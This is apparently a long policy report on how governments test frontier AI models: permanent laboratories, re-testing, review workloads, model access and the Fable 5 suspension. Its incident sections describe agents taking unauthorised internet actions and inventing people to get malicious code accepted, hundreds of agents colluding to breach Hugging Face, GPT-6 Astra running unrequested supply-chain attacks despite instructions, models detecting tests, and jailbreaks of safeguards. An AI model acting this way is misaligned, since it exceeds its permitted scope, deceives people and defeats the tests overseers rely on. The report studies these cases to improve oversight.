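A permanent laboratory could supply that proof. If testers put the flawed software on a realistic test range and a model uses the flaw to reach the controls of a simulated water plant, CISA has good reason to put that flaw at the top of the list. If the model fails in 20 attempts, CISA can probably attend to something else first. Ranking flaws this way would help more than finding another thousand, because repair is the slowest step.

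### When a test causes harm

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times, using seven models and two cyber ranges. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, some of which targeted real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 therefore took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

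In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

No agent broke out of its test environment. UK AISI had deliberately left the internet on so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Setup errors in some runs also made it wrongly appear to the agent that the task had no permitted solution. UK AISI stopped the tests within an hour of noticing the problem on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. Nobody had built a system to watch the tests as they ran, so the institute's general security monitoring had to catch the problem.

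Earlier that month, agents in one of OpenAI's cyber tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its agents were probably responsible.

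Anthropic disclosed a third set of incidents on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some dating back to April. The tests took place at an outside evaluator. Harmful software from one model ran on 15 systems, so the known effects were worse than in UK AISI's case.

### Would a permanent facility contain tests better?

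A government institute, a developer and a private evaluator all lost control of tests in 2026, so government ownership does not by itself prevent such failures. The problems were mostly in how the tests were set up. An experienced team should make fewer set-up mistakes than one that builds a new environment for each review.

Experience can also make people complacent. UK AISI had left internet access on because it judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it concedes that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. A new team with a checklist might have asked why internet access was needed.

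A permanent body can at least apply what it learns. After the July incident, UK AISI said it would restrict internet access, monitor tests in real time and check that each task had a permitted solution. It ran Zero Energy without internet access. The set-up error on that range let the models get further into the simulated network than planned, but gave them no way to reach a real one. A good facility should assume its staff will sometimes make mistakes and limit the damage those mistakes can cause.

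Testing offline can make a model seem weaker than it is, because real attackers can look things up and download tools. Testers can reduce this problem by giving the model local copies of common tools and documents. If a model can already solve a hardened range without the internet, the extra realism of internet access is probably not worth the risk to outsiders.

The stronger objection to a permanent facility is that it might hold unreleased models with their safeguards off, detailed copies of power and water networks, and a list of unfixed flaws, all in one place. That collection would attract foreign intelligence services, and one dishonest employee could do great damage. Gold Eagle raises the same concern, since at its launch the administration had not explained how it would protect the sensitive information it collects.

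The government can reduce this risk by dividing the collection. CAISI could control access to the models, the national laboratories could keep the industrial equipment, and the clearinghouse could hold the list of flaws, with each sharing only what a particular test requires. This would make tests slower and require more coordination. The ranges could also simulate generic water plants instead of copying specific ones, so that a stolen design would not reveal the layout of a real network.

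On balance, the most dangerous tests should be run at a few permanent sites with live monitoring, regular outside inspection and no internet connection. UK AISI has asked METR to review what happened in July, which is a useful start, but inspection before an accident would be better. Question sets can stay with whoever writes them best, because a model answering chemistry questions on a disconnected computer can't break into other systems.

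## What a test on the release date misses

Each test result applies to one version of a model, in one set-up, at one time. A pre-release review takes place in the weeks before launch, when the developer's own staff may already have used the model for months. After launch, the developer, its customers and attackers keep changing what the model can do.

### Use inside the developer

Suppose a company's staff start using a new model for programming and research on 1 March, and the company plans to release it on 1 June. A 30-day review before release would begin on 2 May, after staff had used the model for 62 days. If the model tended to hide mistakes in the code it wrote, or if a spy had copied it in April, the review would come too late.

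Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* points out that a dangerous model can get out through theft or accident even if the company never meant to release it, citing the spread of Meta's early LLaMA model as an example. A law that blocks dangerous releases doesn't prevent this, because the blocked model still exists on the developer's computers. The July break-in at Hugging Face also began in a developer's own test.

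Internal use calls for different tests. Before a public release, testers mainly ask what a criminal could do with the model. When a company's staff use it, the question is what the model might do by itself with access to the company's code and computers. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute published alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its users intend. One of the models tested was a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. In April 2026 the institute published work on whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

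Early testing also leaves time for repairs. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, UK AISI and CAISI attacked several successive versions of the filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Anthropic changed the filters' design in response. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) into a universal one, which works for a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic then used it to improve the safeguards. The company later released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI first. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* observed that the institute had missed the period before launch when safeguards can still be changed.

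An early result can also go out of date if further training changes the model, so testing during internal use can't replace a test of the finished version. The Centre for Future Generations wants safety guarantees even earlier, before a company develops a model. That seems a poor way to close this gap, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist. Testing a model when staff first get wide access to it would close most of the gap, but preventing theft would require better security.

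### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations. Fable 5 was available to everyone, and when its filters flagged a risky request, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered instead.

Governments took part in testing Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to get around the safeguards, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak. Semafor's *Anthropic releases guardrailed version of Mythos for public use* had reported a stronger claim on launch day, that none of the hackers Anthropic tested the model with had succeeded at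 all.

Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of the safeguards within two days. Amazon raised its concerns with senior officials on Thursday 11 June, according to a Politico report summarised in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. It is unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative or at the White House's request. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was one of several technology leaders who spoke to officials that week, according to a Reuters source cited in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*.

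Accounts of the next day differ. Administration officials said they spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic's position said the company suddenly had 90 minutes to withdraw it and had heard nothing beforehand about a national security threat. Both accounts could be true if the 90-minute deadline came at the end of a vaguer conversation.

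The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that it was an "is-informed" letter, a notice to a particular company that it needs an export licence. Anthropic needed one before any foreign national could use either model, even an Anthropic employee in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, three days after Fable 5 became available.

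This was a new use of export law. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had consistently said that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies got access. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the directive. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these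 and future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

Accounts differ on how serious the weakness was. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had given the task behind the most worrying output in Amazon's report to eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and that all eight could produce the same output. It also said that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Mayer Brown, relying on public reporting, describes a more serious problem that exposed the model's unrestricted hacking abilities. Semafor reported that people in the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the method, but it did not report the basis for that suspicion. Anthropic said officials had never raised it.

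Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to play down the weakness. Still, it named the models in its comparison, so others can check it, but the government hasn't published a comparison of its own. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was CAISI's job. His answer doesn't show whether CAISI had examined this weakness before the letter went out.

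### What another test could have changed

Another week of testing before launch probably wouldn't have prevented the suspension. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that UK AISI has found a way to bypass the safeguards in every system it has tested. After a public release, many more people can look for a bypass, and they try different approaches. A review that had to continue until nobody could find even a narrow jailbreak would never end.

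Regular re-tests wouldn't have helped much either, because the directive came only three days after release. A laboratory could have run a useful test as soon as Amazon reported the problem. With Fable 5, a few weaker models and their set-ups ready, testers could probably have found out within a day or two whether the weaker models could do the same thing. If they could, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop attackers, who still had the others. Anthropic made this argument about GPT-5.5 on the evening of the directive, but officials had reason to want independent confirmation.

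Anthropic is now drafting a common scale for such reports with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. These are sensible criteria, and a tester can measure at least the first two by experiment. If Anthropic's account is right, the Fable 5 weakness would score low on the first. But a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own case, and a permanent laboratory could do the scoring instead.

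Re-testing would also have been useful for checking the repair. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts harmless programming work more often. CAISI, as a permanent body, was still there to test the filter. Repairs can be quick when testers and developers already work together. Burges Salmon reports that after CAISI found two vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

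A laboratory couldn't have made officials wait for its answer. Sexton writes that the officials Amazon alerted had not been involved in the earlier safety evaluations. They may not have known what those evaluations had found, or whom to ask for another evaluation.

### A moving model and a moving score

Anthropic was changing Fable 5 even before the directive. Within two days of launch, it had replaced its first safeguards on using the model to develop other frontier models. An 11 June update to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's published account of how it tested the model, refers to the "initial version" of these safeguards. The company can also adjust the "safety margin", the band of probably harmless requests that its filters block as a precaution. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, Anthropic allowed some searches for software vulnerabilities that it had blocked in Fable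 5. A test in May would have measured only one version of safeguards that the company changed several times that summer.

Other people can change a model as well. The Centre for Future Generations cites early studies in which as little as $200 of extra training removed a model's safeguards, and others in which new tools gave a model dangerous abilities it had lacked. Sometimes attacks improve while the model stays the same. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which made every earlier safeguard score less reassuring.

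The software that connects a model to a test can affect the score as much as the model does. Suppose a model scores 60% on a set of long puzzles with standard software that treats every company's models alike, but 95% with software that helps it keep track of what it has already tried.

A score from a test with standard software is better for comparing a model with its competitors, while a score with improved software is closer to what the model can do when someone has worked on the set-up. The second score matters more for a security test because a capable attacker will do that work. If a review in May used the standard software for a hacking test and an outsider built better software in August, the danger would rise sharply without any change to the model. Testers need to run both set-ups each time and record exactly what they used.

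Refusals cause a similar problem. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes an independent test of graduate-level science questions on which Fable 5 came second, with 93.18%. When the testers counted its refusals as wrong answers, it scored 55.56% and fell to 94th place. The lower score is more relevant to a hospital that wants to use Fable 5, but the higher one is a better guide to what a thief could do with a copy of the model without its filters.

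### How long a change goes unnoticed

A developer can tell a laboratory when it updates a model, and the laboratory can test the new version straight away. But testers have to keep checking for weaknesses that only attackers know about, because nobody announces them.

Suppose a laboratory runs a test every *T* days, and the change is equally likely to come at any moment between two tests. The mean delay until the next test is then *T*/2, which is 45 days if the tests are 90 days apart. Monthly tests reduce it to 15 days and weekly tests to three and a half. Halving the delay takes twice as many tests. After a one-time review there is no next test, so the delay lasts until somebody outside happens to notice the change.

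This assumes that the next test will catch the change. If each test catches it with probability *p*, the mean delay becomes *T*(1/*p* − 1/2), where *T* is the time between tests. With monthly tests and *p* = 0.5, that is 45 days instead of 15. Running the test twice as often would save 22.5 days, but making it fully reliable would save 30. A laboratory with a fixed budget may therefore do better to improve an unreliable test than to run it more often.

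### How many runs a comparison needs

Testers also have to decide whether a new score differs from the old one by more than luck. The two versions of Mythos completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 attempts. If we shuffled those nine successes at random between two groups of ten attempts, one group would get at least three more than the other about 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. By the usual convention, a result counts as evidence of a real difference only if that probability is below 5%.

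If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, testers would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at that level, or nearer 50 with Fisher's stricter test. Larger differences can be detected with far fewer runs. If one version failed all five of its runs and the other succeeded in all five, the probability of a split that extreme arising by chance would be about 0.008.

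The 84 runs would cost about $14,000 at $168 each, the median on the Zero Energy range. If each took 15 hours and the laboratory could run ten at once, they would take less than six days, well within a 30-day review. A bigger obstacle is that half of the runs need the old version, which the developer may have withdrawn by then.

Frequent re-testing increases the chance of a false alarm. If a laboratory compares an unchanged model with its earlier version every month, using fresh runs each time and accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm in each comparison, it has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. It should repeat any surprising result before warning a minister.

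### Starting the review again

Only some of the changes described here are modifications by the developer. Supporters of a one-time review can reasonably point out that the law can require a new review whenever a developer substantially modifies its model, as the American AI Security Act would, but that requirement would not cover the other changes.

| Change | Who is likely to know first | Would it restart the review? |
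|---|---|---|
| More training | The developer | Yes, if it is substantial |
| Stricter or looser filters | The developer | Only if the law counts filters as part of the model |
| New tools or test software | Whoever builds them | Probably not, if an outsider does |
| A newly found jailbreak | Whoever finds it | No, because the model is the same |

In the Fable 5 case, only outsiders' knowledge of the model changed between 9 and 12 June, so a clause about modifications wouldn't have applied. It might have applied to the new filter, and the repaired version could then have waited 30 or even 60 days for approval while the weaker version stayed on sale. Lawmakers could exempt repairs, but a hurried repair can introduce a new vulnerability, so somebody should still test it quickly.

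A better clause would also restart the review when credible evidence of a new danger appears. The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule for its private evaluators. Amazon supplied such evidence in June, and it could also come from universities and nonprofits. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, proposes a network of university and nonprofit institutes that would test models before and after release and publish the results.

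But someone has to receive this evidence, decide whether it is credible and repeat the test, with access to the model and its earlier scores. A government that keeps people ready to do this has at least a small permanent laboratory, whatever its legal name. That may be enough for many purposes, since a small team could handle reports as they arrive and hire contractors when a new model needs a full review.

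### Models that recognise tests

Re-testing can't help much if a model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model said significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested. Internally, the model also seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic has so far found only modest effects on behaviour, but these are hard to measure because most of the measurements are themselves tests.

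More runs don't solve this problem. If a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but only 1% of tests, 10,000 test runs will estimate the 1% very precisely and still miss the 5%. Tests can also overstate risk. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, and a model that cheats may get a high score without having the skill the test is supposed to measure.

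A model may recognise a permanent laboratory more easily than a temporary one, because a permanent laboratory reuses its computers and test environments. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute described running an open-source agent called OpenClaw inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of its research platform. Despite the institute's initial precautions, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A review team that starts with new computers would leave fewer such clues, but it would still have to use invented companies and tasks, which a model may recognise as invented.

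Unlike a one-time review, a permanent laboratory can compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, which produces no public record until after release. If a model follows its instructions in every test but not in ordinary work, it is probably detecting when it is being tested. Developers hold the data needed for this comparison, at least for a while. Anthropic, for example, introduced a 30-day retention period for customer data with Fable 5 so that it could investigate jailbreaks. But those records contain private conversations and companies' source code, and customers may not want a government laboratory to read them. The developer could instead run the comparison itself and let the laboratory check the method, but the laboratory would then depend on the company for the evidence it most needs to verify.

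## Keeping pace with model releases

Re-testing adds work for a government that may already struggle to test each new model once. How much work depends on which models count.

Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

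Some of those changes may not be real, because Epoch AI counts any rise in the top score as a new leader. It estimates that the top score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, or about two points every seven weeks, but the margin of error for GPT-5.5 Pro, the leader in June, spans about 12 points.

Most new models never lead the index, but many still matter for security. Epoch's data include at least six models that US developers released in April 2026. The companies' own announcements cover at least seven in September. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash and a cyber version of it, and announced Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, says in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) that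 "the time between model generations is measured in weeks". He was arguing for binding law, but that pace also makes such a law harder to carry out.

### How many reviews would be open at once

Little's law, a standard result about queues, gives the average number of reviews open at any time:

L = λW

Here λ is the number of models that arrive each month, and W is the number of months each review takes. The formula works for any pattern of arrivals, as long as the queue doesn't keep growing.

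Suppose nine models need review each month, seven as in September and two more from smaller developers. About nine reviews would be open at once if each took 30 days, and about 18 if each took 60 days, the longest period in the American AI Security Act.

| Models that get a review | Arrivals per month | Open at once, 30-day review | Open at once, 60-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only new leaders on Epoch's index | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
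| The seven US models counted in September 2026 | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Nine a month | 9 | 9 | 18 |

If each open review needs four testers, nine reviews need 36 and 18 need 72. CAISI had done about 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since its first agreements with developers.

These are averages, but releases tend to cluster. In Epoch's data, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day in February 2026. Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI all released models between 16 and 23 April. An agency with just enough staff for an average month would fall behind in weeks like those.

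An agency that can review fewer models than arrive in an average month never catches up. If six teams each finish one review a month and nine models arrive, the backlog grows by three models a month. Under the American AI Security Act, developers could release a model when the government missed its deadline, so there would be no lasting backlog. Instead, about a third of the models would come out without a finished review, unless officials spread the same people over all nine and reviewed each one less thoroughly.

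### A laboratory has more to test

A permanent laboratory tests new models and re-tests old ones, so its workload also depends on how many models are in use and how often it re-tests each one. If nine new models arrive every month and each stays in use for a year, then by Little's law 108 models are in use at a time. Re-testing each one every three months adds 36 tests a month to the nine for new models, for a total of 45, five times as many as one-time reviews would need.

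A permanent laboratory therefore helps only if it can re-test models with little work. If each model gets *k* re-tests, and each re-test takes a fraction *r* of the work of a full test, the laboratory does 1 + *kr* times as much work as a review that tests each model once. With four re-tests per model, that is five times as much work if each re-test is a full test, but only 1.4 times as much if staff have kept the old set-up and each re-test takes a tenth of the work.

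One-time reviews can also add work. If a law requires a new review after every substantial modification, and each model has two such modifications a year, the agency has to do three full reviews per model. On these numbers, that is about twice the work of the laboratory with short re-tests.

The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI would need $13.7 million a year to monitor AI and run evaluations. Spread over 108 new models a year, that is about $127,000 per model, including re-tests. This would pay for many question sets and range runs, but not for months of expert work on each model.

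Open-weight models add to the testing workload because nobody can withdraw them after release. A laboratory could reasonably stop testing an old one when a stronger open-weight model is available, since most attackers would switch to the stronger one.

### Choosing what to test

Testing fewer models would reduce the workload most. If a government reviewed only new leaders on Epoch's index, it would usually have no more than one review open. But it would have skipped Fable 5, which scored 161.0 when GPT-5.5 Pro already had 161.3. The government later suspended Fable 5. Two equally capable models can have very different safeguards, so a review that covers safeguards can't skip a model just because a competitor's is slightly more capable.

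A fixed score threshold would catch models like Fable 5, but the number of models above it would keep growing. GPT-5 took the lead in August 2025 with a score of 150. By mid-June 2026, more than 20 other models in Epoch's data had reached that score, at least five of them Chinese. A government could raise the threshold when equally capable open-weight models are already available, because holding back one more model would do little to stop attackers. It should be more careful about raising the threshold just because its testers are busy.

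Computing power is a simpler test, because the developer knows the figure before anyone evaluates the model. The FRONTIER Act's threshold counts fine-tuning and other substantial changes to an earlier model, according to the bill text from the Office of Rep. Trahan, so a developer couldn't stay below it by dividing the training into many updates. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10^25 operations. That is below the bill's threshold of 10^26, yet GPT-5 led the index for 61 days.

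Nobody outside the process can do this calculation for Executive Order 14409, because its threshold is secret. In September the administration reached an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for information about the testing framework. The administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

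Short screening can reduce the work further. Suppose a team spends two days on a quick test of each of nine models, and three do well enough to need a full 30-day test. The total is 108 team-days, compared with 270 if all nine got the full test. If six models go on to the full test, the total is 198. But a quick test leaves little time for elicitation, so a dangerous model may look harmless. Testers should therefore set a low bar for moving a model to the full test and accept that some harmless models will get one.

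Testers can also save work when a developer releases several related models. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, and described Terra as competitive with the older GPT-5.5 at half the price. Testers with good records for GPT-5.5 could examine Sol fully and give Terra and Luna only the core tests and a check of their safeguards. The same approach works for updates, but testers need to repeat a few tests outside the area that the developer meant to change, because extra training in programming, for example, may also make a model better at hacking.

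### What NIST is automating

Computers can run and score many tests without much human help. CAISI published draft guidance on these automated benchmarks in January 2026. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the benchmarks work best when tasks are structured, verifiable and stable over time. They work less well when a task is subjective, changes over time or needs people to take part. They therefore suit a set of chemistry questions better than a long attack on a network with human defenders.

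NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), run by a division outside CAISI, is meant to automate general testing. Outside organisations supply private datasets and a task for each, and developers submit models. NIST then tests the models in a closed environment, using the same data, metrics and scoring for all of them. It plans to publish a leaderboard with a measure of uncertainty for each score.

The platform is still very small. It launched with three tests and results from one model, according to the road map that NIST (2026) published on 24 July. NIST aims for the finished platform to be fully automated and have hundreds of tests. The first tasks have little to do with national security. They involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, as MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* and NIST's announcement describe.

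AITE is a promising way to reduce routine work, because developers could check general skills there while CAISI's experts concentrated on weapons and hacking. As currently planned, though, it couldn't take over those security tests, because NIST wants the platform to handle sensitive unclassified data but not classified data. It will also test models in the order they arrive, "as capacity allows". That is fair to developers, but a security agency should test the most worrying model first.

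Setting up a model takes time too, especially an open-weight model that CAISI must run without the developer's help. Early in 2026, CAISI looked for companies to do this. Hansen's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* reports that the requirements include getting newly released models running quickly, increasing capacity rapidly and keeping no data from the tests. Such a contract would let testers start sooner, but they would still have to interpret the results.

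### Sharing the work between countries

If two countries trust each other's tests, each can test half of the models and send its results to the other. NIST lists joint work by UK AISI and CAISI, and an international network of government testers has published a list of key practices. Common methods matter because a country can't easily use a foreign score without knowing which tools and budget the model had.

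The arrangement stops working when only one country can get the model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 25 September 2026) cited reports that UK AISI would not get new models from either company to test. CAISI would then have to do all the pre-release testing itself. The two institutes could still divide up open-weight models, which both can download, and share the work of writing new tasks.

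### Tests that become too easy

Even with enough staff, a laboratory can fall behind because its tests can no longer measure the newest models. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026 METR gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It therefore could not say how far past 16 hours the model's horizon might be.

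Longer tasks would help for a while. Recent estimates by UK AISI and Anthropic suggest that time horizons double about every four months. If that continues, tasks twice as long would keep the test useful for only four more months, and tasks ten times as long, about 160 hours each, for 13 more months. Human experts would also have to attempt the tasks to measure how long they take people. If three experts each attempted 20 of the 160-hour tasks at $100 an hour, this would cost $960,000.

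The Institute for Progress's expectation that tests will last for many years therefore seems plausible only for tests of whether a model can do one dangerous thing at all. Tasks that show a model can break into an ordinary office network will still show this when every new model passes them. A laboratory can keep such tests for screening and for tracking weaker open-weight models while it writes harder ones for the leading models. AITE's method of collecting datasets from outside organisations could make it easier to find material for these harder tests.

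### What a delay costs

Castro worries that approvals would slow useful releases, and points to the five to nine years the FAA takes to review new aircraft. A 30-day review would be far shorter, but 30 days is still about 60% of the median time a model spends at the top of Epoch's index. After a 60-day review, a model might no longer be the best available by the time the public could use it.

The clearest evidence of an actual delay is the 12-day wait for GPT-5.6. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch beforehand. Sam Altman told staff that officials would approve access customer by customer. About 20 organisations got the preview, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Officials can consider 20 customers individually in a few days, but they couldn't do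 this for thousands of customers or for nine launches at once, so this one case is weak evidence of how long delays would be under a regular system.

A fixed delay is less harmful than it may seem. If every developer waits 30 days, models still come out in the same order and at the same rate, only a month later. At the recent pace of progress, the public would be using models that score about one point lower on Epoch's index than the ones it could use without the delay.

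Foreign competitors wouldn't wait for American reviews. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored about the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025, so the American lead by this measure was roughly six months. A 30-day review would cut that lead in public releases by a sixth, and a 60-day review by a third. The delay needn't slow research inside the companies, which can keep working on the next model during the review.

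Backlogs would cause longer and less predictable delays. If the agency with six teams made every developer wait for a finished review, it would have a queue of 18 models after six months. A newly submitted model would then wait about three months for its 30-day review to begin.

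## Access to models, weights and secure computers

Even a government with no backlog can test only what it can access. Access can range from using the public product to holding a complete copy of the model on the government's own computers, with several levels in between.

| Access | What it lets a tester learn | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | How the released product behaves | The developer can see the test questions |
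| Early use through the developer's servers | Which problems need fixing before release | Details of an unreleased product could leak |
| Safeguards-off access | What the model can do, and tries to do, when no filter stops it | The tester controls a more dangerous model than the public does |
| Written reasoning and training information | Why the model may have acted as it did, and whether it had seen the test before | The developer could lose trade secrets |
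| Weights | How the model works internally, and how it does on tests the developer can't see | Someone could steal the model |

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without the developer.

### Testing through the developer's servers

Testing the public version needs no special permission, and it is the best way to find out what an ordinary customer can do. But every question passes through the developer's computers. If Scale AI sends its 600 private DualChem questions to a company's public model, it has to trust the company not to keep them for training.

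Early access has the same drawback, but it gives testers time to learn how a product works. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI's team learned the design of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, before attacking the released version. The team found two flaws but at first thought other protections made them useless to an attacker. After more analysis, it combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the complete attack worked about half the time. Testers new to the product might have stopped at the first conclusion. However, this is OpenAI's own account, and it doesn't show how much of the success came from early access rather than the team's skill.

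### What special access revealed about GPT-6 Astra

Before OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, UK AISI gave the model hacking tests and checked whether it attacked anything outside the task. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such attacks, were off. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), this let testers measure what the model attempts when nothing blocks it.

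Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that in 29.2% of its runs Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did, though it took a smaller set of tests.

UK AISI then told Astra more clearly that anything not listed was off limits. On the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, complete attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. The drop is too large to plausibly be luck, so clear instructions help a great deal. But an 8% failure rate would still be alarming in a product that thousands of companies use, even if ordinary work rarely resembles those scenarios.

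A tester who saw only Astra's actions, and not its written reasoning, might have concluded that it had misunderstood the rules. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that it sometimes took this as approval even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In other runs, it reasoned that an action was out of scope and went ahead anyway, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

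A model's written reasoning isn't a complete record of how it reaches a decision, and a developer that penalizes suspicious reasoning during training may teach the model to write reasoning that looks more innocent.

Astra may also have detected that the test was a simulation. UK AISI used Petri, a tool in which other language models simulate the outside world, so Astra's actions could not reach a real person or network. The institute called the model's awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its results and said this awareness might explain some of the behaviour.

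The test is good evidence that Astra had a tendency its filters would normally hide, but it doesn't show how often Astra would attack a real target. OpenAI released the model with its filters on, and later that month shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that version "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority. OpenAI based that decision on its own tests, and it is unclear whether the British findings influenced it.

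### Using safeguards-off results

A score measured with safeguards off describes a model that the public can't normally use. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that its Zero Energy results don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards on. Help Net Security notes that the tests also didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

Testers learn most from running the same tasks with a model's filters on and off. Suppose a model completes 60% of a set of harmful tasks with its filters off and 3% with them on. The filters stop 95% of the harmful tasks the model could otherwise complete, and the danger will rise sharply if someone gets around them. A tester who sees only the 3% can't tell whether the filters are blocking the model or it simply can't do the tasks.

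The risks of this access became clear in July, when agents in UK AISI's own tests took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and spent about two months improving its security with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The Astra test drew on the July incidents and came before the September release, so it almost certainly took place during the pause. A laboratory can therefore use simulation to keep studying a dangerous tendency while it repairs its own security.

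Information about a model's training carries less physical danger, and evaluators can use it to answer questions they can't settle by running the model, however many times they try. A developer can check whether the model saw a test's questions, practised on the same cyber range, or earned rewards for behaving well in situations that looked like tests. Companies guard these details because competitors could learn from them. Full records of a model's reasoning are also valuable because a competitor can use them to train a cheaper imitation. CAISI has agreements with five competing developers, so it has to keep each one's secrets from the others.

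### What the weights add

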